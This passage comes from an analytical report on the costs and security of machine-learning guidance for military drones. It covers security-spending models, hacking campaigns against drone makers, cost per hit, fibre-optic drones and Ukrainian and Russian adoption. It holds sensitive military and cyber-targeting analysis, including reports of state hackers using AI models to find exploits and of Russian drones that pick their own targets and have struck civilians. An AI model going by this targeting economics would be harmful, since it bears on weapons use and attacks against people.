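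This suggests protecting the things the drones share, such as the update server, the signing keys and the training data. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes a similar choice, in which the defender can guard single sites or pay for measures that protect all of them, such as intelligence and border defence. Securing the update server is a measure of this kind. If it costs $1 million, that comes to $20 for each of 50,000 drones.

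Powell also considers dangers that can be deliberate or natural, such as disease, which may come from a bioterror attack or an ordinary outbreak. A drone's vision model can likewise fail because the enemy changed its camouflage or because it snowed. Faster retraining helps in both cases, so it is worth paying for even if the enemy never attacks the model. Protection that works only against printed patches is useful only if the enemy uses them.

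A drone company's owner may weigh security spending differently from a defence ministry. In Bier's model, separate owners spend too much on security because each one benefits when an attacker moves on to somebody else. A central planner would not pay for protection that only shifts the attack from one of its own assets to another. Bier also notes that owners can spend too little on computer security. A company that keeps out a virus also protects those it would have infected, and they may leave the work to that company.

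Drone makers that share suppliers are probably closer to the second situation. A small supplier that loses its customers' passwords bears only part of the damage, so it may spend too little on protection unless the customers or the ministry pay for more.

### Defences the enemy can't see

Bier and her co-authors found that a defender does better by making its defences public, because hidden defences don't deter attackers. Nets over a depot or guns around an airfield deter attackers because they are visible, but encryption and careful testing do so only if the owner announces them and the enemy believes it.

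Visible defences can also reveal weaknesses. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines the case where a defender knows which site is weak but the attacker doesn't. Spending more on that site makes it safer but may reveal that it is weak. Software updates raise the same problem. An enemy who recovers one drone with an update and one without it can compare their software, find the flaw that the update fixed, and use it against drones that haven't been updated yet.

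Bier adds a threshold K to the model, and an attack happens only if the attacker's expected gain exceeds it. K represents the downsides of attacking, which can include retaliation or lost foreign aid. When K is very high, attacks are rare and defences mostly go unused, which is why countries spend little on defending themselves against allies. War probably lowers K a great deal. Russia and Ukraine are already striking each other, so hacking a drone maker adds little risk of retaliation. A state spying on a country it is at peace with has more to lose.

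### How much to spend on protection

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information. They use three quantities: t is the chance that somebody attacks, v the chance that an attack succeeds without extra protection, and λ the resulting loss. With no extra spending, the expected loss is

t × v × λ

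"The Economics of Information Security Investment" shows that, for two broad classes of protection, the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss from a security breach and is usually much less.

A simple case shows where the number comes from. Call the expected loss E, and suppose that spending z dollars reduces it to E × e^(−αz), where α measures how effective the spending is. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss:

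z + E × e^(−αz)

The total is lowest when z = ln(αE)/α, provided that αE is greater than 1. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(αE)/(αE), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when αE equals e (about 2.72). The best amount to buy is smaller if protection is less effective than this, because it isn't worth as much, and also if it is more effective, because less is needed.

For the 50,000 drones, if an attack is certain, the expected loss is $3.75 million and the limit on security spending is about $1.4 million, or $28 per drone. This limit is a useful check on a company that wants to sell a $200 security chip for every $500 drone, at least if the drone's price is a fair measure of the loss.

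Gordon and Loeb also find that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend money, because it can be too expensive to protect. Model weights on drones that regularly crash behind enemy lines may be an example. A force might do better to assume that the enemy will get the weights and spend the money on replacing the model quickly.

The theory fits war badly in two respects. It covers one company facing a limited loss, and Gordon and Loeb say it isn't meant for national assets or catastrophes. It also treats the probability of an attack, t, as fixed, so better protection never leads the attacker to choose another target.

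That second assumption can make protection look much less useful than it is. Suppose the attacker could expect a $3 million profit from another target. Reducing the success rate against the drones from 50% to 41% lowers the attacker's expected profit from $3.65 million to just under $3 million, so the attacker switches targets. With t fixed, this improvement appears to save the fleet's owner about $0.7 million, but it actually saves the whole $3.75 million, unless the other target belongs to the same armed force or the enemy can attack both.

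### Spies at drone companies

Espionage is the best public evidence that attackers want what drone makers have. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) describes attacks on three defence companies by Lazarus, a hacking group aligned with North Korea. According to Security Affairs' *Lazarus targets European defense firms in UAV-themed Operation DreamJob*, the attacks began in March 2025 and hit a metal engineering firm, an aircraft-parts maker and a defence contractor.

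The hackers almost certainly got in by offering employees attractive fake jobs. In the usual version of this trick, the victim receives a job description and an altered PDF reader to open it with. The PDF reader installs malware, which in this case gave the hackers full control of the computer.

ESET, a security company, thinks the hackers probably wanted to steal designs and manufacturing know-how, at least partly for drones. One of the malicious files contained a reference to drones. One victim makes at least two drone models used in Ukraine and helps supply a type of single-rotor drone that North Korea is trying to develop. This fits the idea that attackers choose targets where V is high, and that V depends on what the attacker lacks. North Korea may value a factory's production methods more than a neural network, and ESET doesn't mention machine learning among the hackers' targets.

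The link to drones is weaker than the headline suggests. Only some of the three companies were heavily involved in drones, and ESET had also seen the same malware in attacks on an Indian technology company, a British industrial automation company and an Italian aerospace company. Lazarus steals money as well as secrets, and fake job offers are cheap and work in almost any industry.

In Taiwan, investigators partly revised their account of the attacks. Trend Micro, a security company, described hackers who were particularly interested in drone makers and apparently linked to Chinese-speaking groups in *TIDRONE Targets Military and Satellite Industries in Taiwan* (2024). It inferred that their purpose was espionage from the kind of data such firms hold. It also noticed that several victims used the same business-management software.

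That software led to a larger operation. Trend Micro's *Earth Ammit Disrupts Drone Supply Chains Through Coordinated Multi-Wave Attacks in Taiwan* (2025) links TIDRONE to VENOM, an earlier campaign by the same hackers. VENOM's victims included heavy industry, media, technology and healthcare companies in Taiwan and South Korea. TIDRONE also hit payment services. Trend Micro says it initially judged that the hackers were focusing on drones because several infected companies had close ties to the industry, and that this assumption guided the rest of its investigation. Investigators who expect to find drone makers among the victims may look harder for them.

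The hackers' methods support the argument about shared software. They broke into suppliers through flaws in web servers, stole login details, and used trusted connections to reach the suppliers' customers. They sometimes put malicious code into a supplier's software and sometimes only used its remote-management tools. One break-in could give them access to many companies, so a supplier with little worth stealing could still be a valuable target.

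The hackers' choice of tools is also weak evidence that value mattered. In VENOM they relied mostly on free, publicly available tools, but in TIDRONE, which concentrated on military companies, they used malware they had built themselves. Accepting a higher c suggests that they expected a higher V. However, free tools also make hackers harder to identify, so cost may not have been the only reason for the difference.

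### Why the number of attacks proves little

Google's *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026) says that makers of new military technology, especially drones, have attracted "unprecedented attention" from Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean hackers. It describes one Russia-linked group that registered hundreds of web addresses imitating those of Western defence contractors, possibly to steal passwords. The contractors worked on aviation, precision munitions and surveillance as well as drones.

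Google sees a large share of the world's internet traffic, so its judgement deserves some weight. But Google gives no earlier figure for comparison, and it has a reason to stress the threat because it promotes its cloud services to armed forces in the same document.

Growth in the drone industry could also explain a rise in attacks. If the number of drone makers triples and attacks on them double, each company is a third less likely to be attacked than before. New companies also tend to hire quickly and may have weak security, which makes fake job offers and stolen passwords work better. Attacks could therefore increase because they are more likely to succeed (a higher p), even if the targets are no more valuable (the same V).

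To test this fairly, researchers would compare how often hackers attack drone makers and similar companies that make something else. For instance, if hackers attacked 20 of 100 drone makers and 40 of 400 other defence companies of the same size, with equally good security, the drone makers' rate would be twice as high. To learn whether machine learning matters, researchers would also need to compare drone makers that use it with those that don't. None of these security companies has published such a comparison.

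The public record is also uneven. Spies try to stay hidden, so their work becomes known mainly when a security company finds it, often on a customer's network. Saboteurs may want publicity. In July 2025, hackers claimed to have badly damaged the Russian drone maker Gaskar and said that "thousands of drones" would not reach the front any time soon. Gaskar acknowledged only an attempted attack and said its facilities were still working. The Record could not verify the hackers' claims. In such cases the attacker has reason to exaggerate the damage and the victim to play it down, so the size of even a known attack may remain uncertain.

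### Factories and crews

Armed forces also attack the drone industry with explosives. Since April 2024, Ukraine has repeatedly sent long-range drones against the Yelabuga site in Tatarstan, where Russia makes Geran attack drones more than 1,000 km from the front. When the strikes began, Gerans mostly flew to fixed coordinates using satellite and inertial navigation. The number of drones the factory produced gave Ukraine good reason to attack it, whether or not those drones used machine learning.

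Both armies also hunt drone crews, and Rubicon, a specialised Russian drone organisation, has made Ukrainian operators one of its main targets. The value model explains this well, because a crew that flies ten $500 drones a day uses $150,000 worth in a month, and trained people are harder to replace than drones. If terminal guidance makes each drone three times as effective, stopping the crew is worth about three times as much to the enemy.

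Drone crews were already targets when pilots steered every drone by hand. They work within range of enemy weapons, and their radio signals and the drones' flight paths can reveal where they are. Machine learning might make them safer if it lets them work from further back or transmit less. The available evidence can't show how much attacks on crews depend on their value rather than on how exposed they are.

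A data centre that trains models for many drones would be an obvious target by the same reasoning. There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone striking a data centre because it trained drone models. An enemy may not know which building does this work, and engineers with a backup of the weights could continue elsewhere.

### Is AI making attacks cheaper?

AI tools can lower c by helping attackers find flaws and write programs that exploit them. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group reports its first case of criminals probably using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular web-based administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, which is an example of the shared-flaw strategy. Google's researchers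 think they may have stopped the attack by finding it early.

Hackers working for states are using AI too. Google's researchers saw one group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Another group told a model to act as a security expert and look for flaws in the firmware of TP-Link routers. The router example is probably the closest to drones, because a router is also a small device whose built-in software an attacker can extract and study.

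The report describes no attack on a drone and doesn't say how much money or time AI saved. AI's effect on c for military drones is therefore unknown, but the model shows which targets would become worth attacking if c fell. In the earlier example, each drone in the fleet adds $75 to the attacker's expected gain (0.5 × 0.3 × $500). An attack that costs $100,000 is worthwhile only against a fleet of more than about 1,300 drones, while one that costs $10,000 is worthwhile against a fleet of 134. The $30 million aircraft becomes a worthwhile target only when c falls below $300,000.

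AI may not reduce the total cost by that much, because an attacker still has to obtain the drone's software, test the exploit and find a way to deliver it. If finding the flaw accounts for $60,000 of the $100,000 and AI cuts that part by 90%, the attack still costs $46,000, and the smallest fleet worth attacking has about 610 drones.

Defenders can use the same tools. Google has one AI agent, Big Sleep, that looks for flaws and another, CodeMender, that fixes them. If AI halves both the attacker's cost and the chance that an attack succeeds, the smallest fleet worth attacking stays at about 1,300 drones. However, a fix lowers that chance only after it reaches the drones, which may take months if they are stored in crates.

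## When is deep learning worth its costs?

The purchase price of a weapon that often misses can be misleading. Artem Veselov's opinion piece in Militarnyi, *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026), argues that the cheapest drone rarely gives the cheapest result. Cost per hit is a better measure, since it includes the drones that missed and the money spent keeping the software accurate and secure.

By this measure, deep learning seems worth its cost for a force that flies thousands of cheap drones into heavy jamming. The advantage is much smaller for skilled pilots with a good radio link. It is also unclear how much of the gain a simple hand-written tracker would provide, because no public trials seem to compare one with deep learning.

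### The cost of a hit

Let d be the price of the drone, m the price of the guidance module, and h the share of launched drones that hit. F is what the force spends on upkeep and security in one update cycle, and N is the number of drones it launches in that cycle. Then

cost per hit = (d + m + F/N) / h

A $400 drone that a pilot steers by hand, with a 15% hit rate, costs $400 / 0.15 = $2,667 per hit. With a $70 module and a 75% hit rate, it costs $470 / 0.75 = $627 per hit, before upkeep and security. The table uses an assumed $1 million per update cycle for upkeep and security.

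| Drones per cycle | Upkeep and security per drone | Cost per hit | Hit rate needed to match manual flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,000 | $3,293 | 93% |
| 654 | $1,529 | $2,665 | 75% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,960 | 55% |
| 10,000 | $100 | $760 | 21% |
| 100,000 | $10 | $640 | 18% |

Deep learning breaks even at about 654 drones per cycle. For a force that launches 1,000, it remains worth its costs until enemy countermeasures push the hit rate below about 55%. A force that launches 10,000 can tolerate a much worse model.

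The break-even point depends on how many times the module multiplies the hit rate. If that number is r, the module is worth buying when

F/N < (r − 1) × d − m

Here r is 5, so the right-hand side is 4 × $400 − $70 = $1,530, and the break-even point is $1 million divided by $1,530, or about 654 drones. The formula also shows that accuracy is worth more on a more expensive drone. If each drone also carries a $100 warhead, the break-even point falls to about 520 drones.

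### Where the numbers come from

The hit rates in this example are the midpoints of two ranges from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS bases these figures on interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct. However, it gives no count of flights, and some of the companies sell these systems.

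The ranges also fit poorly with CSIS's statement that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, because going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold increase. If the true multiple is 3.5, the break-even point rises to 1,075 drones.

*Ukraine’s autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale* (Smith, 2026) reports that Major Maksym Gromov's unit launched 608 Lupynis drones with autonomous guidance in five months, and that 436 of them, or about 72%, hit. This is the best public count, and with that many launches, chance alone would move the rate by only about four points either way. However, Gromov presented the figures at an event that the drone's maker, The Fourth Law, helped organise, and the article gives no manual hit rate for the same unit.

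The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a module that takes over for the last 500 metres of a drone's flight. CSIS gave its price as $50 to $100, and by April 2026 it cost about $50 on Brave1, a Ukrainian military marketplace (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*). DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* puts the price at about $70 and cites preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%.

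The maker's own claims vary. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) repeats a claim of two to five times the success rate for 10–20% more money. In Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*, the maker's chief executive claims two to four times the effectiveness for about 10% more. Even a doubling, the lowest claim, would be worthwhile, but at that rate a $70 module would need about 3,000 drones per cycle to break even.

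Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, is wary of such claims. "War's also a business," DroneXL quotes her as saying. She added that AI software helps a company compete.

The $400 price is better supported. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports it for a drone used in combat. The Vyriy-10 with a TFL-1 costs 18,500 hryvnias, or about $445, according to Scroll.media. If the TFL-1 module adds 10% to the price, the plain drone costs about $404. With these prices and Gromov's hit rate instead of the assumed 75%, the break-even point is about 670 drones, almost the same as before.

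The $1 million per update cycle is an assumption, and the break-even point is proportional to it. Maven's year of labels cost $24 million, an average of $2 million a month. At $2 million per cycle, the break-even point would double to about 1,300 drones. Ukrainian costs are probably lower. Bondar called small models "way cheaper" in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. At $100,000 per cycle, the break-even point would be about 65 drones.

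A single brigade can reach these numbers. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs around 2,500. It would launch 654 drones in about eight days at 2,500 a month, or in more than two months at 300 a month.

Spread across a whole country's drones, the fixed cost per drone is almost zero. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that Ukrainian industry can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 670,000 a month. But N includes only drones that share a model, and Ukrainian developers often train models for one type of drone and one part of the front. If those drones were split equally among 100 models, each model would be used on about 6,700 drones a month, which is still ten times the break-even number. A model for a rare drone might not reach that number.

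### How often to pay for an update

A force can reduce F/N by updating its model less often, but the model then becomes less accurate. Suppose the hit rate is 75% just after an update and falls five percentage points each month until the next one. Each update again costs $1 million.

| Time between updates | 1,000 drones a month | 10,000 drones a month | 100,000 drones a month |
|---|---|---|---|
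| 1 month | $2,028 per hit | $786 per hit | $662 per hit |
| 2 months | $1,386 | $743 | $679 |
| 6 months | $1,061 | $811 | $786 |

Of these three schedules, the smallest force does best with an update every six months and the largest with one every month. A large force therefore gets a more accurate model and a lower fixed cost per drone. The five-point monthly loss is only an illustration, and accuracy may instead drop suddenly if an enemy introduces a new camouflage net.

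Real success rates change over time. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone, may be recovering after "a long and steep decline" in effectiveness. A cost per hit calculated from one good month could therefore be misleading.

### Jamming makes manual flying look worse

Terminal guidance helps most when the link fails near the target, so its value depends on how much jamming there is. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of sorties hit the intended target and exploded, while enemy jamming brought down 31%.

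Among the flights that escaped enemy jamming, the hit rate was therefore 43/69, or about 62%. If guidance had made that jamming harmless and done nothing else, the team's hit rate might have risen from 43% to 62%. At Jajcay's price of about $500 per sortie, a $70 module with a $1 million update cycle would then break even at about 6,500 drones per cycle.

Guidance might help more than this by correcting pilots' mistakes, since even experienced operators routinely missed their targets or hit trees. It would not fix a dead battery or a faulty warhead. In about 10% of the team's sorties, the drone reached the target but the charge failed to explode.

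The next table shows how jamming affects the comparison, assuming that a skilled pilot hits 60% of the time with a working link and never when jammed, and that a guided drone hits 75% of the time in both cases. The drone, module and update costs are the same as in the first example.

| Share of flights jammed | Manual hit rate | Drones per cycle to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | about 33,000 |
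| 30% | 42% | about 4,100 |
| 50% | 30% | about 1,900 |
| 75% | 15% | 654 |

CSIS's low manual rate may therefore describe ordinary pilots under heavy jamming. Its interviewees put the rate for skilled operators at 30–50%. The table also makes guided drones look better than they are, because jamming can cut the link before the pilot has found a target to lock on to.

Units also count their results differently. Jajcay's success rate falls from 43% to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. Comparing one unit's hits per launch with another's hits per request could make guidance look almost twice as good as it is.

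Hit rates also depend on the choice of targets. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. In Gromov's unit, 284 of the 436 hits (65%) were on moving vehicles and people, so easy targets probably don't explain the unit's high hit rate.

Ukraine's reward scheme may affect which drones crews choose for which targets. Crews earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. According to Scroll.media, a kill with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias ($240). The bonus is several times the price of the guidance module, so crews might save guided drones for targets they are confident of destroying. A fair trial would therefore assign guided and ordinary drones to targets at random.

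### Would a simple tracker do as well?

CSIS's 70–80% figure is for drones with autonomous navigation, which doesn't always require deep learning. The Kyiv Independent reports that many existing last-mile systems work rather like a camera's autofocus, while the TFL-1 uses neural networks to identify targets. Any software that can hold a lock on a target without a radio link would probably provide some of the improvement over manual flying.

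A hand-written tracker still needs a camera and a computer, so its hardware may not be cheaper. The Russian machine-vision module described earlier cost an estimated $120 to $150, more than a TFL-1. The tracker saves money mainly because it needs no labelled images or retraining. If both modules cost $70 and the tracker has no upkeep, the two cost the same per hit when the tracker's hit rate is

0.75 × 470 / (470 + F/N)

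If each update cycle costs $1 million, a force that launches 1,000 drones per cycle should pay for deep learning only if the tracker's success rate is below 24%. This threshold rises to 62% for 10,000 drones and 73% for 100,000, so the largest force should pay for deep learning even if it raises the success rate by only two percentage points.

DroneXL attributes the brigade's rise from 20% to 80% to software that can follow a target through shadows and tree cover instead of just locking on to pixels. This suggests that deep learning has a large advantage in wooded terrain. But the 20% may have come from manual flying rather than from drones with a simple lock, in which case the brigade's data can't show what a simple tracker would have achieved.

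### The fibre-optic alternative

A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable can resist jamming without a machine learning model, so there is no model to update. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn away if it is the wrong one. With terminal guidance, the pilot may lose that chance when the radio link fails.

In a May 2025 interview for *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), a drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade said that fiber-optic drones hit their targets about 50% of the time and that one with 10 km of cable costs about $1,200. That is about $2,400 per hit, only slightly less than the $2,667 for manual radio drones. Compared with fiber-optic drones, deep learning breaks even at about 750 drones per cycle.

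The commander's 50% figure applied to fully functional drones, and results vary with distance and quality. Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* reports that Ukrainian fibre drones reached their targets 10–30% of the time at up to 15 km, and up to 50% of the time with 10 km spools. Russian drones reached theirs 80% of the time at up to 20 km, according to intercepted radio messages. Vyriy's founder, Oleksii Babenko, blamed cheaper Ukrainian electronics that lose the control signal in the cable. His company also sells AI-guided drones.

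If Ukraine could achieve an 80% hit rate at the same $1,200 price, each hit would cost $1,500. Deep learning would then need about 1,500 drones per cycle to compete, so a good fibre drone could be the better choice for a small force.

Fibre has since become much more expensive. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that the price rose from $4–5 per kilometre to $20, and sometimes $30, in early 2026, partly because AI data centres also need fibre. DroneXL (2026) found Western suppliers quoting $33–35. An increase of $15–30 per kilometre would add $150–300 to the price of the Azov commander's 10 km drone and raise its cost per hit to $2,700–3,000.

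The difference grows with distance. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media (2026) said that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. That is five times the price of the Vyriy 15, a $500-class drone with AI terminal guidance that reportedly hit a target 110 km away (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*).

Fibre cables also break. DroneXL (2026) describes a drone with a radio backup that takes over if the cable snaps, for about $60 extra. On a $1,200 drone, the backup pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 50% to 52.5%. The radio can be jammed, but the drone relies on it only after the cable has failed.

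Ukraine has kept buying fibre-optic drones despite higher prices. Its armed forces received 374,000 of them through the Defence Procurement Agency's contracts in 2025, and by April 2026 they had received more than 92% as many again, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Conditions vary along a long front, so an army has good reason to buy both kinds.

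### What the cost per hit leaves out

The formula gives every hit the same value. The helicopter in Chiu's report was worth $19 million, enough to pay for 19 assumed update cycles, while a second strike on a wrecked truck may achieve nothing. Guided drones may also miss a tank's weak spot, as noted earlier. Before upkeep, a guided hit costs about a quarter as much as a manual one, so guidance saves money only if guided hits are at least a quarter as likely to destroy the target as manual hits.

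Other weapons may be cheaper still. Jajcay puts a mortar shell at under $100, so a mortar that needs six shells to hit a target costs less per hit than a guided drone, at $627. He could not recall striking a target beyond the range of mortars. Gromov's unit, however, used guided drones to extend the zone it could cover from three kilometres to ten, and a drone can also chase a moving truck.

A strike on the wrong person or vehicle counts as a hit if nobody recognises the mistake. In the remarks quoted by DroneXL, Bondar said AI still can't reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The danger is greatest when the software chooses the target, but a tracker can also switch to something else after the pilot has lost the video.

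The cost of damage to friendly vehicles is at least partly measurable. If guidance causes one additional strike on a friendly $100,000 vehicle in every 1,000 hits, it adds $100 to the cost of each hit. One in every 49 would cancel the entire $2,040 saving per hit before upkeep. These figures exclude harm to the people inside. Civilian deaths don't belong in this calculation, because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians however much money an army saves.

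A higher hit rate makes crews safer, because they launch fewer drones per hit and give the enemy less time to find them. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions. At that pace, a crew with a 15% hit rate needs an average of 6.7 sorties and 100 minutes per hit, compared with 1.3 sorties and 20 minutes at 75%.

Delivering drones can also put people at risk. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a crew commander said his unit's vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to bring fibre-optic drones that turned out to be defective. If the drones work, needing 133 instead of 667 for 100 hits means far fewer such trips.

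Training is also quicker. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while Jajcay describes a basic course for FPV pilots that takes about five weeks. Soldiers still need to fly the drone to the area and recognise a target, so the shorter training can't replace the whole course.

Ease of supply and use can justify a higher price. The US Marine Corps chose two munitions that cost much more than ordinary FPV drones, and Small Wars Journal (2026) links that choice to where the Marines plan to fight and how they would supply their units. A force that has to ship every drone across an ocean may prefer to send fewer, better ones.

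### When crews stop trusting the software

A guidance failure can cost a force more than the drones it destroys, because crews may stop using the guidance. Suppose a force launches 1,000 guided drones per cycle, but after a week of failures the crews switch off the guidance on half of their flights. The average hit rate falls from 75% to 45%, while the force still pays for the modules and the update. Each hit then costs an average of $3,267, more than if the force had never bought the software.

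Poor results can quickly damage a drone's reputation, as happened with the HX-2, an AI-guided strike drone from the German company Helsing. A Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT* recorded hits in only five of 14 cases. With so few flights, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The reported causes of the misses included unstable video and limited target acquisition. In another trial, only 25% of the drones launched, and sources blamed the catapult, which better vision software would not fix.

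Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that the setbacks reduced demand. Helsing disputed the high failure rate at take-off and said that the unit that took part in a recent test had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. It also claimed a hit rate near 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but good results on a test range don't show how a drone performs under Russian jamming.

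Trust in a drone maker can recover after early failures. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a sergeant said that Helsing's earlier HF-1 also began badly, but that the company responded to feedback and the drone now hits more than 50% of its targets in the Pokrovsk area. Skydio spent years repairing the reputation it lost in Ukraine when Russian jamming defeated its older X2 drones. Early users therefore bear part of the burden of making a system work, which a mature product's average hit rate doesn't include.

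### A few expensive aircraft

A reusable aircraft needs a different calculation because it normally survives its mission. Let P be its price, q the chance of losing it on each mission, and M the number of missions each of N aircraft flies per update cycle. Leaving out fuel and staff, the average cost per mission is

q × P + F / (N × M)

The V-BAT, the American reconnaissance drone that Ukraine ordered, costs about $1 million, according to DroneXL. A $1 million update adds only 0.5% to the price of each aircraft in a fleet of 200 V-BATs, but it more than triples the $470 price of each strike drone in a fleet of 1,000.

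Suppose each V-BAT flies ten missions per cycle and the force loses one aircraft in every 100 missions. A fleet of 200 then loses 20 aircraft per cycle, and an update pays for itself if it saves one of them. A fleet of ten loses only one, so the update would have to prevent every loss to break even.

Fixed costs may also be higher for such aircraft, which often carry several sensors and need more testing. The one-year American contract for delivering AI models, described earlier, averages about $8 million a month. If a single fleet of 200 had to cover a similar cost, the software would have to save eight aircraft a month to break even.

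The benefits include successful missions as well as saved aircraft. In a 2024 demonstration described by CSIS, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT about 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km. It found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The drone's maker, Shield AI, called its software for navigating without GPS crucial to the mission. One such success could justify the cost of several updates, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often the aircraft would have failed without the software.

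A bad update is also much more expensive on these aircraft. If a bad update makes all 1,000 strike drones in a cycle miss, the force loses $470,000 worth of drones. If it raises the loss rate of the 200 V-BATs from 1% to 2% per mission, the force loses another 20 aircraft, worth $20 million. The operator of a small fleet therefore has reason to update less often and test each version for longer.

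Such a force may also have cheaper ways to get the same result. The first V-BATs in Ukraine used frequency hopping and stronger radio links to deal with jamming, rather than full autonomy. As long as the link works, the force can also run its models on the ground, where engineers can update them without touching the aircraft and an enemy can't recover them from a wreck.

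## What have armed forces decided, and how has it turned out?

Armed forces at war have mostly bought simple software for cheap drones and accepted that some of it would fail. Ukraine gives its drones narrow tasks, such as following a target that a pilot has marked. Russia does this too, but has also used drones that apparently choose targets without any link to an operator. The United States and Germany, which have had more time, want to be able to change the software on expensive uncrewed aircraft without depending on one supplier.

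The results are mixed. Most publicly known failures involved launchers, radios or airframes, and a more accurate machine learning model would not have prevented them.

### Ukraine: narrow functions on cheap drones

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. This was a small experiment, since Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, according to CSIS, or about 200 times as many. One maker charged $50 to $100 for a guidance module. At that price, the AI hardware for all 10,000 drones would have cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

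Ukraine had no written strategy behind this purchase, but its commanders broadly agreed on taking soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more of them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people steered remotely. For an army short of soldiers, a drone that often fails can be worth buying as long as nobody has to stand next to it.

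The authorities also made guidance modules easier to buy by approving them as separate components. This should let several drone makers use the same module, although engineers still have to adapt it to each type of drone. However, crews bear much of the burden of early faults.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian drone company told reporters in the summer of 2024 that weak guidance algorithms were limiting machine vision. In May 2025, another manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The software also had trouble following moving targets. Developers were short of money, computing power and AI specialists.

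Both armies therefore turned to fibre-optic drones while the software improved, which was a sensible hedge. This also makes the slow start for AI guidance in 2024 and early 2025 weak evidence of how useful the finished product would be.

By 2026, AI terminal guidance was in wide use on Ukrainian drones, and Ukrainian industry could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. If the share with AI had stayed at one in 200, that would be about 40,000 drones a year. The real number is probably much higher, but how much higher is unclear.

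CSIS reports that crews with autonomous navigation often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Using eight or nine drones per hit means a hit rate of about 12%, which is consistent with the range CSIS gives for manual flying.

Ukraine has also tried giving software a bigger task. In May 2025, officials announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and can reportedly find and strike targets by itself. It can return for another mission if it stays within 100 km. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how effective or autonomous the drone actually was, because it was still in battlefield testing.

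### Russia: quick adoption and foreign parts

Russia often lets others take the early risks. Volunteers and civilian engineers build a new drone, units try it at the front, and the state pays for mass production if it works. Bondar gives the Molniya as an example. The state avoids paying for failed designs, but volunteers have already paid for them and soldiers have relied on them.

Bondar finds that Russia has kept developing and using the V2U, the clearest case of a drone choosing its own targets, despite civilian casualties. In each mistaken strike, Russia loses a cheap drone and its engineers gain some information, while people on the ground are harmed. An army that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to field such a system earlier than one that counts everyone's losses.

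V2Us have flown in small groups, with coloured wings that let them recognise one another. Jamming can't interfere with this method because it doesn't use radio, but Ukrainian forces can see the colours too and might be able to copy them.

Russia also saves money by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. These are mainly language models, so they matter more for software on the ground than for a drone's vision. Nobody can take back a model that Russia has already downloaded, but Russia's opponents can download and study the same weights.

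Hardware is a more serious dependency. Of the AI-relevant parts that Bondar traced in Russian unmanned systems, American companies accounted for about 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. China supplied less than 9% of all the parts. Sanctions have evidently not stopped the supply, though they may have made it slower and more expensive. If Russia lost access to a processor, its engineers would have to adapt their models to another one and test them again.

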